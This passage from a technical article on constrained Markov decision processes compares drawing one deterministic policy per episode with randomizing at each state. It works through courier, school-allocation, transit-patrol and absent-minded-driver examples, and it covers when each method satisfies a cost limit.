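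The matching per-state policy stays with probability 10/11 at each visit. Its cost has a mean of 5 and an expected square of 50, so the variance of the cost is $50 - 5^2 = 25$. About 6.1% of runs under the lottery have more than 20 stays, compared with about 1.6% under the per-state policy.

| Rule | Variance within policies | Variance between policies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier, lottery | 0 | 9 | 9 |
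| Courier, fresh draws | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Stay-or-quit, lottery | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Stay-or-quit, fresh draws | 25 | 0 | 25 |

A designer can remove the variance between policies by drawing only among policies with equal expected costs, but this sometimes rules out the best expected reward. To achieve that reward, the courier has to mix a policy whose expected cost is above the limit with one whose expected cost is below it, and the gap between the two costs produces the variance.

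### Lotteries that vary less than fresh draws

Lotteries vary more in these two examples, but not always. Suppose an agent makes two successive decisions in different states, each with one option that costs 1 and another that costs 0. We can write its four deterministic policies as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

The agent could toss a fair coin at each decision, or toss one coin in advance to choose between two of the four policies.

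| Method | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over (1,0) and (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh draw at each decision | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Lottery over (0,0) and (1,1) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three methods choose each option half the time, so they have the same occupancy measure and an expected cost of 1. One lottery always pairs a high-cost decision with a low-cost one, which makes the covariance between the two costs −1/4. The other lottery pairs either two high-cost decisions or two low-cost ones, so its covariance is +1/4. Drawing afresh at each state gives zero covariance. Which policies the agent mixes can therefore matter as much as whether it uses a lottery.

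The courier had no such choice because there were only two deterministic policies to mix. With a clock, the courier could use ten others, each fast at one particular step and careful at the rest. Drawing one of these ten uniformly at random makes every step fast with probability 0.1, as before, but the total cost is always 1. The same probabilities at every step can therefore give the total cost a variance of 0, 0.9 or 9.

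An agent that remembers its earlier choices can get the same result without drawing a policy in advance. In the two-decision example, it could toss a coin at the first decision and then choose the opposite action at the second. Its total would still be 1 in every episode, even though it randomizes during the episode. A per-state policy can't do this unless the state records the earlier choice.

### Random assignment

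Economists have the same freedom when they allocate school places or courses by lottery. In *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, Budish, Che and colleagues (2013) start from an expected assignment, a table of each person's probability of getting each object. This table corresponds to the occupancy measure, and a complete assignment corresponds to a deterministic policy. They ask when a planner can find a lottery over complete assignments that matches the table and meets every constraint in every outcome.

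One of the paper's examples has four students and three schools. The first school has two places and must admit exactly one of students 1 and 2, who each have a 0.5 probability of going there. If every student drew a school independently, the first school would get both of them or neither half the time. The paper's lottery instead draws one of three complete assignments, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each assignment sends exactly one of the two students to the first school.

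Even when every outcome is feasible, some lotteries are fairer than others. Suppose two people rank four objects in the same order, and each person should get each object with probability 1/2. A coin toss could decide who gets the two best objects and who gets the two worst, but the result would always be unequal. Another lottery with the same probabilities gives each person one of the two best objects and one of the two worst.

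This has the same structure as the two-decision example, with the best objects in place of costs. The first lottery gives a person either zero or two of these objects, while the second always gives one. Tossing a separate coin for each object would give zero, one or two. Budish and colleagues exclude the first lottery, which is unfair, by adding an artificial constraint that each person gets exactly one of the two best objects. They generalize this into a method that limits how much a person's utility can vary between outcomes.

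Whether a suitable lottery exists depends on how the constraints overlap. Each constraint sets a whole-number minimum and maximum for the total over some set of person-object pairs, such as all the places at one school. A collection of these sets is a hierarchy if any two are disjoint or nested. If the planner can divide all the constraint sets into two hierarchies, every table that meets the constraints on average can be produced by a lottery that meets them in every outcome. For problems with a constraint on each person and each object, the paper proves that no weaker condition guarantees this for all possible quotas.

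The proof resembles the polytope argument for occupancy measures. Under the condition, the corners of the set of possible tables contain only whole numbers, so each corner is an actual assignment. Any table is a weighted average of these corners. The argument also shows that every constrained total stays close to its mean, because each outcome rounds that mean up or down to a neighbouring whole number.

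The paper applies this to a sports schedule. Two leagues have nine teams each, and every team must play 15 games against the other league. Playing each opponent equally often would require $15/9 \approx 1.67$ games per opponent, which is impossible in a single schedule. A lottery over schedules can match that average while, in each one, every pair meets once or twice and every team plays exactly 15 games.

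When the condition fails, a table can meet every constraint on average even though no single outcome meets them all. Suppose there are three yes-or-no allocations, written as 1 or 0, and each pair must add up to 1. Giving each allocation a probability of 1/2 satisfies all three constraints on average. But no outcome can satisfy all three, because the second and third allocations must both differ from the first, which makes them equal, so they add up to 0 or 2.

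Violations can also be small. In a school example with two overlapping quotas, Budish and colleagues find a lottery that exceeds one quota by at most one student, so a planner who can't accept the extra student can lower that quota by one.

The algorithm for drawing an assignment also randomizes in stages. It splits the table into a weighted average of two tables that are each closer to whole numbers, picks one at random, and repeats until only whole numbers remain. The constraints hold because each draw depends on the results of the earlier ones.

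### Transit patrols

In *TRUSTS*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2012) faced the same issue when scheduling ticket inspections for the Los Angeles Metro, which had no turnstiles. Passengers could learn to avoid predictable patrols, so the schedule had to be random. In the model, a state is a station at a particular time, and the patrol can ride a train or stay. To maximize revenue, a linear program chooses the expected number of inspections for each ride or stay. A second procedure, similar to the splitting algorithm for policies, turns these numbers into a probability distribution over complete patrol routes.

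The resulting lottery could contain patrols that were too long for a shift, because the linear program limited only the average length. In the paper's example, a line has two legs of equal length, and a patrol may be at most one leg long. Patrols can start at either end of the line but not in the middle. The program's solution covers each leg half the time, which is possible only if half of the patrols cover both legs and the other half cover none. The average length is then within the limit, but half of the patrols exceed it. Neither a different lottery nor a fresh draw at each station would change this.

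The other difficulty was that some routes changed trains, or moved between train and station inspections, too often for officers to follow reliably. The choice of lottery does affect how often officers must switch. Suppose a patrol starts at station A or C, reaches B an hour later, and ends at A or C an hour after that. One pair of routes turns back at B (A–B–A and C–B–C) and requires one switch per route, while the other pair continues in the same direction (A–B–C and C–B–A) and requires none.

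If the two policies in a pair are equally likely to be drawn, both pairs cover each of the four rides equally often. So does an officer who tosses a coin at B. All three methods have the same occupancy measure, but the expected number of switches is 1 for the first pair, 0 for the second and 1/2 for the coin toss. The numbers can differ because a switch depends on two successive actions, and the occupancy measure counts each action separately.

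Yin and colleagues solved both problems by adding history to the state. They made a copy of the timetable for each starting time and deleted everything after the end of the shift, so no route in the new model could be too long. They also recorded the patrol's last action in the state, which let the linear program penalize the expected number of switches.

For four-hour patrols without a penalty, the average number of switches ranged from 18.6 on the Gold Line to 26.7 on the Red Line. Accepting a 3% loss of revenue brought the average below 10 on all four lines. On the Red Line, 68.9% of patrols had more than 20 switches without the penalty. A penalty that cost 0.3% of revenue cut this to 31.2%, and one that cost 3% eliminated them.

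Revenue also depends on which inspections occur together, since an evader inspected twice on one trip pays only one fine. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, who developed the patrol system further, point out that average coverage doesn't determine revenue. Suppose a trip has two legs, a patrol inspects each leg on half of all days, and every inspection covers all passengers. If both inspections fall on the same days, an evader pays a fine on half of the days. If they fall on different days, the evader pays every day. If they are independent, the evader pays on three days in four.

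The effect was small in the simulations that Delle Fave and colleagues ran with Metro data. Revenue always exceeded 99% of an upper bound that counts repeated fines, which suggests that patrols rarely checked the same rider twice.

In trials, officers often had to stop to write citations, make arrests or deal with emergencies. They then missed the next train on their route and often abandoned the rest of the schedule. *Game-theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Jiang, Yin and colleagues, 2013) replaced the random draw of a whole route with a per-state policy, which gives action probabilities for every station and time, including those that a patrol reaches only after a delay.

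In simulations of the Red Line with six patrol units, three-hour shifts and ten-minute delays, revenue from the per-state policy fell by 3.6% as the probability of a delay at each inspection rose from 0 to 25%. Revenue from the fixed routes fell by 75.4% if officers gave up after the first delay, and by 37.0% if they instead chose actions at random after it.

This comparison reflects more than the two ways to randomize. The planner had chosen the fixed routes on the assumption that delays never happen, and a route, unlike a deterministic policy, has no instructions for states off the route. Delle Fave and colleagues show that headquarters could draw an action for every station and time before the shift and produce each patrol with the same probability as the per-state policy, because time only moves forward and so no patrol can visit the same state twice.

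## When a lottery reproduces the full distribution of episodes

An equal episode distribution is a stricter standard than equal visit counts. Two methods that meet it also give the same variance of the cost, the same chance of ten fast steps and the same value for every other statistic of an episode.

In *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, Main and Randour give a simple test for this. Call the states and actions so far, ending with the current state, a history. Two policies have the same episode distribution exactly when they give the same action probabilities after every history that can occur. To see why, write $h_t$ for the history at step $t$ and $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ for the probability of the action taken there. An episode then has probability

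$$\nu(s_1)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The environment determines the starting probability $\nu$ and the transition probabilities $p$, which are the same for every policy, so only the action probabilities can change the distribution of episodes.

The courier's two methods fail this test at the second step, because only the lottery is certain to repeat the first action.

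### Making every draw in advance

Kuhn's theorem says that the two ways to randomize are equally powerful for an agent with perfect recall, meaning one that never forgets what it has observed and done. The theorem allows the lottery to include deterministic policies that use the whole history. Given any policy that randomizes as it goes, the agent can build a matching lottery as follows:

1. List every history after which the agent may have to act.
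2. For each history, draw one action with the policy's probabilities, independently of the other draws.
3. Put the results in a table. The table fixes one action for every history, so it is a deterministic, history-dependent policy.
4. Follow the table for the whole episode.

No history can occur twice in an episode, because every step makes it longer. The agent therefore uses each entry at most once, and an unused earlier draw has the same distribution as a fresh one.

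The courier has 1 possible history before the first step, 2 before the second, and so on up to 512 before the tenth, for a total of 1,023. But the probability of "fast" is 0.1 after every history, so one draw per step is enough. Ten draws give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible ten-step plans, and a plan with $k$ fast steps has probability $0.1^k\,0.9^{10-k}$. Each plan leads to a different episode, and fresh draws at each step can produce all 1,024 episodes, so the lottery needs at least 1,024 plans, whereas matching the visit counts took only two policies.

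*Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* defines a mixture of policies as a policy with the same episode distribution as a lottery over them. For its finite mixtures of deterministic stationary policies, however, it requires only the same occupancy measure. It also cites an earlier proof that every policy is a mixture of deterministic policies in the first, stronger sense. If a policy depends only on the state and the time step, the deterministic policies in its mixture can also depend only on these, as the courier's 1,024 plans do.

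### From a lottery to a rule with memory

Kuhn's theorem also allows a lottery over policies to be replaced by randomization during the episode, using memory of past actions. Instead of drawing one of the two policies beforehand, the courier can choose "fast" with probability 0.1 at the first step, remember the chosen action and repeat it nine times. The possible episodes and their probabilities are the same.

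In general, suppose that a lottery draws deterministic policy $d_i$ with probability $w_i$. A history rules out every policy that would have acted differently at some earlier point. The probability that the lottery's next action is $a$ is therefore

$$\Pr(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_{i\,:\,d_i \text{ fits } h,\ d_i(h) = a} w_i}{\sum_{i\,:\,d_i \text{ fits } h} w_i}.$$

The denominator is the total weight of the policies that fit the history so far, and the numerator is the weight of those that also choose $a$ next. The ratio follows from Bayes' rule, and the transition probabilities cancel because the environment responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it.

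The lottery over the ten plans that are each fast at exactly one step gives each plan probability 0.1, so the courier is fast at the first step with probability 0.1. If the courier was careful at the first step, nine plans remain and one of them is fast at the second, so the probability of being fast rises to 1/9. It is 1 after nine careful steps and 0 after any fast step. A courier who randomizes at each step with these probabilities always finishes with a total cost of exactly 1, as does a courier who draws one of the ten plans in advance.

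These probabilities depend on the history, so the rule isn't a per-state randomized policy. Converting the lottery to a per-state policy by dividing visit counts replaces these probabilities with a single average for each state. The lottery and the per-state policy have the same episode distribution only if the formula gives the same probabilities after every possible history that ends in the same state.

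### States that the agent visits at most once

Suppose two deterministic policies differ only in state $s$, and the agent never visits $s$ more than once in an episode. Drawing one of them at the start of each episode, with probabilities $w$ and $1-w$, then gives the same episode distribution as choosing between their two actions at $s$ with the same probabilities and following their common actions everywhere else.

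This is because both policies fit every possible history until the agent reaches $s$, so the updating formula leaves their weights at $w$ and $1-w$. The agent never faces that choice again, so it no longer matters afterwards which policy it drew.

If the agent can return to $s$, the two methods differ whenever both policies have positive probability. Under the lottery, the agent repeats its earlier action on the second visit, while a fresh draw may change it. The odds need no adjustment when the agent cannot return, but the stay-or-quit model allows returns, which is why the matching odds there were 10/11 instead of 1/2.

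Planners who work with a fixed number of steps usually include the time step in the state. "At the depot at step 3" and "at the depot at step 4" are then different states, so no state can recur within an episode. With one constraint, an optimal lottery needs only two deterministic policies, which can differ in a single state. Because the agent visits that state at most once per episode, drawing a policy before the start produces the same distribution of episodes as making the same draw in that state.

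Suppose the courier has a clock and the limit on expected cost is 1.5. One optimal lottery chooses between "fast at step 1 only" and "fast at steps 1 and 2" with equal probability. The two plans differ only at step 2, so the courier could instead toss a fair coin at that step. Either way, the total cost is 1 in half of the episodes and 2 in the other half.

Not every optimal solution has this form. Choosing "fast" with probability 0.15 at each step has the same expected reward and cost, but it randomizes at all ten steps, so reproducing its distribution of episodes requires a lottery over 1,024 plans.

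With two constraints, an optimal lottery may need three policies, and its distribution of episodes can differ from that of randomizing at each state even if no state recurs. Suppose again that an agent makes two successive decisions, each costing 0 or 1, and that it draws the policy (0,0), (1,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/3 each. Neighbouring policies in this list differ in only one decision. The first decision costs 1 with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. If the agent drew separately at each decision with these probabilities, it would produce (0,1) in $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$ of episodes, but the lottery never produces it.

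A lottery over all four policies removes the difference if it gives each policy the probability that separate draws at each state would give it: 2/9 for (0,0), 4/9 for (1,0), 2/9 for (1,1) and 1/9 for (0,1). The same method works for any per-state policy if no state can recur, as in the transit example.

### Controllers with finite memory

In Kuhn's theorem, the agent can remember everything and draw from infinitely many policies, which no real controller can do. Main and Randour study how much of the theorem still holds for controllers with a finite number of memory states. Such a controller starts in one memory state, and at each step it picks an action based on its memory and the state of the MDP, then updates its memory. The initial memory state, the choice of action and the update can each be random or deterministic.

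| Random parts | Example | What the controllers can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always careful | Only deterministic behaviour |
| Start | A lottery over finitely many finite-memory policies | More than with no random parts |
| Action | A fresh draw at each state | More than with a random start |
| Start and action | A lottery over per-state randomized policies | More than with random actions alone |
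| Update, plus start or action | Drawing a new policy after every step | Everything that a finite-memory controller can do |
| Update only | A fixed first action, then random changes of memory | Not comparable with the start, action, or start-and-action types |

A finite-memory lottery always has an equivalent controller that randomizes only its actions. The new controller tracks which policies still fit the history and applies the updating formula, but this can take a lot of memory.

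In Main and Randour's example, roughly, an agent draws a number from 1 to $n$ and keeps it. Chance then takes the agent through a series of numbered rooms. In each room the agent answers "yes" if the room has its number and "no" otherwise, and at the exit it announces its number. The agent has to remember only one of $n$ numbers.

A second agent starts without a number and draws each answer at random as it goes. If it has answered "no" in every room, it must choose at the exit among exactly the numbers it hasn't denied, so it has to remember that set. With $n$ numbers, there are $2^n - 1$ possible sets. For 20 numbers, the second agent needs at least 1,048,575 memory states, while the first needs 20.

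A lottery over finitely many deterministic policies cannot always reproduce the episode distribution of a policy that randomizes at each state. Suppose that an agent in a one-state model tosses a fair coin at every step, forever, to choose between two actions. Any sequence of $k$ actions has probability $1/2^k$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, so every endless sequence has probability zero. Each deterministic policy produces only one endless sequence here, because the environment adds no randomness. A lottery over finitely many of them must therefore give at least one endless sequence positive probability, so it cannot have the same episode distribution.

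A finite lottery can also fail to match a per-state policy when episodes end. In the stay-or-quit model, the earlier per-state policy quits with probability 1/11 on every visit. Each deterministic policy in a finite lottery either quits on some fixed visit or never quits. After the latest of these visits, the lottery produces no more quits, but the per-state policy still does. Only a lottery over infinitely many quitting times could match it. A ten-step limit avoids the problem because the number of possible plans is then finite.

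An agent can also combine the two ways to randomize. Suppose that it tosses a fair coin before the episode. On heads it never acts fast, and on tails it tosses a new coin at every step to decide whether to act fast. If the agent hasn't acted fast in the first $k$ steps, the updating formula gives "fast" a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2(2^k + 1)}$$

at the next step. The probability falls from 1/4 to 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on, but never reaches zero, and half of all endless episodes contain no fast step at all. A finite-memory controller that randomizes only its actions cannot do this. It has finitely many memory states, so if "fast" always remains possible, its probability never falls below some positive minimum, and the agent eventually acts fast with probability 1.

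Random updates remove the remaining limits. A controller with random updates and random actions can do without a random start by adding one memory state. It can instead do without random actions by storing a deterministic policy in memory, following it for one step and then drawing another.

An agent can convert a per-state policy into a lottery over deterministic policies by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and comparing it with the action probabilities in each state. With 20 states and two actions in each, these probabilities divide the interval at no more than 20 points, so the lottery contains at most 21 deterministic policies. Per-state randomization is equivalent to repeating this lottery at every step, with a new number each time, instead of once per episode.

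### Matching a few averages

Often the designer needs to match only a few numbers that depend on the episode distribution, rather than the whole distribution. In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour show that a small lottery is enough for this, even if the numbers are not sums of rewards over steps. They define a payoff as any function that assigns a number to each complete episode, subject to a technical measurability condition. A payoff could be the total cost, or 1 if the cost exceeds some level and 0 otherwise, in which case its mean is the probability of exceeding that level.

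The theorem requires every payoff to be universally integrable, meaning that its absolute value has a finite mean under every policy and from every starting state. All bounded payoffs qualify, including the indicator of any event, whose mean is the event's probability. For any policy and any $d$ such payoffs, a lottery over at most $d+1$ deterministic policies can produce the same $d$ means. These deterministic policies may need to use the history, unlike those in the earlier results about additive rewards.

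For example, fresh draws give the courier a mean cost of 1 and a 26.4% chance of a cost above 1. The lottery over "always fast" and "always careful" has the same mean but only a 10% chance of a cost above 1. If the courier has a clock, a lottery over three plans can match both numbers. It picks a plan with no fast steps 26.4% of the time, one fast step 47.2% of the time, and two fast steps 26.4% of the time. The full distribution still differs, because this lottery never produces a cost of 3, as fresh draws sometimes do.

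The proof starts from Kuhn's idea of making every random draw in advance. An infinite list of random numbers between 0 and 1 can determine all of a policy's random choices, so each list corresponds to one deterministic policy. The means under the original policy are averages of the means under these deterministic policies. There may be infinitely many such policies, and most of the proof shows that finitely many can match the averages exactly.

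Exact matching can fail if a payoff has an infinite mean. Suppose an agent can wait, earning 1 per step, or leave permanently. The two payoffs are the total reward and whether the agent ever leaves. The agent tosses a fair coin when it has waited 1 step, 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on, and leaves on the first heads. It leaves after $2^r$ steps with probability $1/2^{r+1}$, so each possible leaving time adds 1/2 to the expected reward. The expected reward is therefore infinite, although the agent leaves with probability 1.

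No finite lottery over deterministic policies both leaves with probability 1 and has infinite expected reward. If the lottery includes "never leave", the probability of leaving is below 1. Otherwise, every policy in it leaves after some fixed number of steps, so the expected reward is finite. The agent can still leave with certainty and make its expected reward as large as it likes by always waiting a large enough fixed number of steps first. Main and Randour prove that finite lotteries can approximate expected payoffs in this way whenever every payoff has a well-defined expectation, possibly infinite, under every policy.

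### Agents that forget

All of these results rely on perfect recall, which means that the agent remembers all its past observations and actions. An agent can have perfect recall even if it sees only part of its surroundings. If it forgets some of its past observations or actions, randomizing at each step can produce distributions of episodes that no lottery can.

The standard example is the absent-minded driver, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver on a motorway passes up to two exits. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for passing both. The exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed one.

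The driver has only two deterministic policies. "Exit" means leaving at the first exit, for a payoff of 0, and "continue" means passing both, for a payoff of 1. Any lottery over these policies has an expected payoff of at most 1. If the driver instead makes a fresh draw at each exit and continues with probability $p$, the expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The driver's expected payoff is largest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Randomizing separately at each exit lets the driver pass the first exit and take the second, an episode that no policy in the lottery can produce.

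Kuhn's construction fails here because it needs a separate table entry for each exit. The driver can't tell the exits apart, so there is only one entry, and the driver uses it twice. A driver who could remember passing the first exit would take the second and get 4.

A lottery can't match even the expected number of times the driver takes each action. With $p = 2/3$, the driver continues $2/3 + 4/9 = 10/9$ times and exits $1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9$ times on average. A driver following the policy "continue" continues twice, so the lottery would have to draw that policy with probability 5/9. A driver following "exit" exits once, so the lottery would have to draw that policy with probability 5/9 too, but the two probabilities add up to more than 1.

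Piccione and Rubinstein also saw in this example an inconsistency between planning and acting. Suppose the driver plans always to continue, but on reaching an exit thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving then appears to be worth $(0+4)/2 = 2$, more than the 1 from following the plan. In a reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver* argues that the considerations at the two stages differ, but that a careful analysis removes the paradox. This dispute doesn't affect the comparison between 1 and 4/3, which concerns only the choice of a plan before the trip.

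*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes a similar problem for robots with limited sensors and no memory. In one example, an agent moves through a maze in which two cells look the same from inside. If it always takes the same action in those cells, it loops and never reaches the reward. Every deterministic memoryless policy therefore fails, and so does every lottery over such policies. An agent that chooses randomly between east and west each time it enters one of those cells eventually reaches the reward.

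Another of their examples has $n$ states that all look the same to the agent. Each state has one correct action, which earns 1 and takes the agent to a random state. Any other action earns −1 and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes the same action eventually gets stuck in a state where that action is wrong, so its long-run average reward is −1. A lottery over such policies therefore also averages −1. Choosing uniformly at random at every step is correct $1/n$ of the time, for an average of $2/n - 1$, which is 0 with two states. Montúfar and colleagues prove that the amount of randomness a memoryless agent needs for an optimal policy depends on how many states look the same to it.

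### Pseudo-random seeds

Most software that randomizes at each step uses a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed and computes every later "draw" from its internal memory. With a given seed, the program is deterministic, because the same sequence of observations always leads to the same actions. If the software picks the seed at random before the episode, it runs a lottery over deterministic programs, even though the code looks like a policy that randomizes at each state.

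This is Kuhn's construction in practice. The programs in the lottery are usually not stationary policies, because the generator's memory changes with every draw, so the action can change between visits to the same state. The agent's behavior therefore depends mainly on which deterministic rules the lottery can draw, and little on whether randomness enters before or during the episode.

A small change in the code can turn one kind of lottery into another. If the courier's program takes the next number from its generator at every step, different seeds can produce different mixtures of fast and careful steps, much as fresh draws would. If the program instead restarts the generator from the same seed at every step, it gets the same number ten times, so the courier is either fast throughout or careful throughout, as in the two-policy lottery.

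A program could also compute each number from the seed and the current state. Each seed would then give a stationary deterministic policy, which takes the same action on every visit to a state. With an ideal generator, this would reproduce the per-state policy's distribution of episodes if no state could recur. The one-state courier, however, would again repeat its first action until the episode ended.

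Real random number generators only approximate independent draws. A 32-bit seed allows at most $2^{32}$ different programs. There are $2^{40}$ possible sequences of 40 coin tosses, so at least 255 in every 256 can never occur.

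## What it means for one run to satisfy a constraint

A policy is feasible when its expected cost is within the limit. For a lottery over deterministic policies, that expectation also averages over policies the agent could have drawn but didn't. Checking the drawn policy's expected cost, or the run's actual cost, against the limit can therefore give a different result.

### Before the draw, after the draw, after the run

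Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode, $D$ the policy that the agent draws, and $b$ the limit on expected cost. One can check the limit at three moments, which economists call ex ante, interim and ex post:

- Before the draw, a lottery satisfies the limit if $\mathbb{E}[C] \le b$.
- After the draw, it satisfies the limit if $\mathbb{E}[C \mid D = d] \le b$ for every policy $d$ in its support.
- After the run, it satisfies the limit if the realized cost is at most $b$ in every run that can occur.

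Each condition implies the one above it, because an average of numbers that are at most $b$ is also at most $b$. The reverse doesn't hold.

A probability-threshold constraint might limit the probability that the cost $C$ exceeds some level $L$ to at most $\delta$. Before the policy is drawn, the constraint is $\Pr(C > L) \le \delta$. After the draw, it is $\Pr(C > L \mid D = d) \le \delta$ for every policy $d$ in the support. After the run, the cost has either exceeded $L$ or not, so a guarantee that covers every run requires $\Pr(C > L) = 0$.

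A per-state randomized policy makes no draw before the first step, so the first two checks give the same result at the start of an episode. The table shows the results of all three checks for the courier, first with a limit of 1 on the cost and then with a 15% limit on the chance of a cost above 1.

| Constraint | Moment | Lottery | Fresh draw at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at most 1 | Before the draw | Satisfied, mean 1 | Satisfied, mean 1 |
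| Cost at most 1 | After the draw | Violated by "always fast", mean 10 | Satisfied, mean 1 |
| Cost at most 1 | After the run | Violated in 10% of runs | Violated in 26.4% of runs |
| At most 15% chance of a cost above 1 | Before the draw | Satisfied, 10% | Violated, 26.4% |
| At most 15% chance of a cost above 1 | After the draw | Violated by "always fast", 100% | Violated, 26.4% |

Which check matters depends on who is affected. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) recommends expectations for the aggregate behaviour of many instances of a system, and probabilities for individual runs. A planner can also use both, as in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015), which optimizes expected long-run averages only over strategies for which a run's average reaches a given value with at least a given probability.

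What the agent controls also matters. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses an example by Haviv in which chance alone decides whether the process enters one part of the model, while the agent's decision can lead to other parts. If the limit has to hold in every run, no policy is feasible. The paper instead puts a separate limit on the expected cost in each part that depends on the agent's decision, and none on the part that the agent cannot avoid. The same reasoning supports checking a lottery after the draw, because the agent chose which policies the lottery could draw but did not choose the environment's chance events.

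### Why a useful lottery includes a violating policy

Checking after the draw has a price. Suppose a lottery draws policy $d_i$ with probability $w_i$, and that this policy has expected reward $r_i$ and expected cost $c_i$. If every $c_i$ is at most $b$, each policy in the support is feasible on its own. The lottery's expected reward is an average of theirs, so

$$\sum_i w_i r_i \le \max_i r_i.$$

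The best policy in a lottery's support does at least as well as the lottery itself, and the agent could follow that policy every time. So if a lottery does strictly better than every feasible deterministic policy in the class it draws from, at least one policy in its support violates the limit.

The only feasible stationary deterministic policy, "always careful", earns 0, so the courier's lottery must include "always fast" to earn 1. If deterministic policies can also use a clock, a plan that is fast exactly once earns 1 at a cost of 1, so a lottery offers no improvement and need not include any plan that violates the constraint.

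The proof uses only the fact that the objective is an expected value, so it also works for probability-threshold constraints. With several constraints, at least one drawn policy must violate a constraint, though different policies may violate different ones.

If costs cannot be negative, a large violation must be unlikely. By Markov's inequality, the agent draws a policy with an expected cost of $kb$ or more with probability at most $1/k$. The courier's lottery reaches this bound because it gives probability 1/10 to a policy whose expected cost is ten times the limit.

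*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) describes the problem as "error cancellation". A mixture of policies comes close to meeting the constraints on average, while individual policies violate different ones. The paper's remedy is to count only the excess over a limit and give no credit for staying below it:

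$$\sum_i w_i \max(c_i - b,\, 0) \le 0.$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so the condition holds only if every policy in the support meets the limit. For the courier's lottery, the sum is $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$. The paper argues that its training procedure then yields at least one individual policy that approximately solves the stricter problem. This fits the proof above, since a lottery over compliant policies cannot perform better than the best of them.

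### Tossing the coins in advance

Drawing one policy per episode seems objectionable because a courier who draws "always fast" knows before the first step that the expected cost is ten times the limit, and sets off anyway. A courier who randomizes at each state never starts a run knowing that its expected cost exceeds the limit.

But that difference depends on when the courier tosses the coins. Kuhn's construction lets the courier make all ten draws before leaving without changing the distribution of episodes. Of the 1,024 possible plans, 1,013 have at least two fast steps and so cost more than 1. A check before departure would find one of these violating plans 26.4% of the time, compared with 10% for the two-policy lottery. The earlier proof doesn't require these violations, because a single fast step already earns 1, but drawing separately at each step still produces them.

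The same thing happens with the stay-or-quit agent in a random environment. Suppose each stay has a cost of 1 and the limit is 5. Half the time, the agent's lottery draws "always stay", which has an expected cost of 10. If the agent instead tosses the coins of the matching per-state policy in advance, it gets a plan to stay $n$ times and then quit, which has an expected cost of $10(1 - 0.9^n)$. This exceeds 5 when $n$ is 7 or more, which happens with probability $(10/11)^7 \approx 51.3\%$.

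The two methods are almost equally likely to produce a violating plan, but the violations are smaller with the per-state policy. Its violating plans have an average expected cost of about 7.6, compared with 10 for drawing one policy per episode.

Fixing the coins in advance therefore removes the difference in principle between the two methods, but two practical differences remain. One is when somebody can first foresee the breach. With the lottery, the courier's expected total cost jumps from 1 to 10 as soon as the courier draws "always fast". With fresh draws, if the courier has been fast $k$ times in the first $t$ steps, the expected total is

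$$k + 0.1 \times (10 - t).$$

A fast first step raises it from 1 to 1.9, but a total above 1 is not certain until the second fast step.

An early warning is useful if someone can still act on it. A supervisor who sees the draw can stop an "always fast" run before it incurs any cost. But if the supervisor always does this, only "always careful" remains, and the courier earns nothing. With fresh draws, the supervisor could instead forbid fast steps after the first one. The cost would then never exceed 1, and the courier would still earn 0.651 on average, which is the probability of at least one fast step. Software that computes its draws from a seed is an intermediate case, because the seed fixes all the draws at launch, but nobody can know them in advance without running the generator.

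The other difference is the size of the breach.

| Courier with a limit of 1 | Lottery | Fresh draw at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cost above 1 | 10% | 26.4% |
| Average excess in those runs | 9 | 1.32 |
| Average excess over all runs | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Breach becomes certain | Before the first step | At the second fast step |

With fresh draws, the courier breaches the limit more often but by much less.

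### The chance of exceeding a limit in one run

The limit on a run's realized cost can differ from the limit on expected cost. In the table, only the realized-cost limit changes, and the courier's two methods stay the same.

| Limit on realized cost | Lottery exceeds it | Fresh draws exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 65.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 10% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 10% | 1.3% |

Each run under the lottery has a total cost of either 0 or 10, so the chance of exceeding the limit is 10% for every limit below 10. With fresh draws, the chance falls quickly as the limit rises. The lottery is safer if the limit is 0 or 1, and fresh draws are safer if it is from 2 to 9.

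If a designer replaces the expected-cost constraint with a probability threshold, the better method depends on the threshold. Suppose the courier may have at most a 10% chance of incurring any cost. The lottery can still draw "always fast" with probability 0.1, which gives an expected reward of 1. With fresh draws, the courier has to lower the probability of "fast" to about 0.0105 per step, which gives an expected reward of 0.105.

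If the courier may instead have at most a 5% chance of a cost above 3, the ranking reverses. The lottery can draw "always fast" with probability 0.05, for an expected reward of 0.5. A courier who draws afresh at each step can raise the probability of "fast" to 0.15, for an expected reward of 1.5.

### Runs that never end

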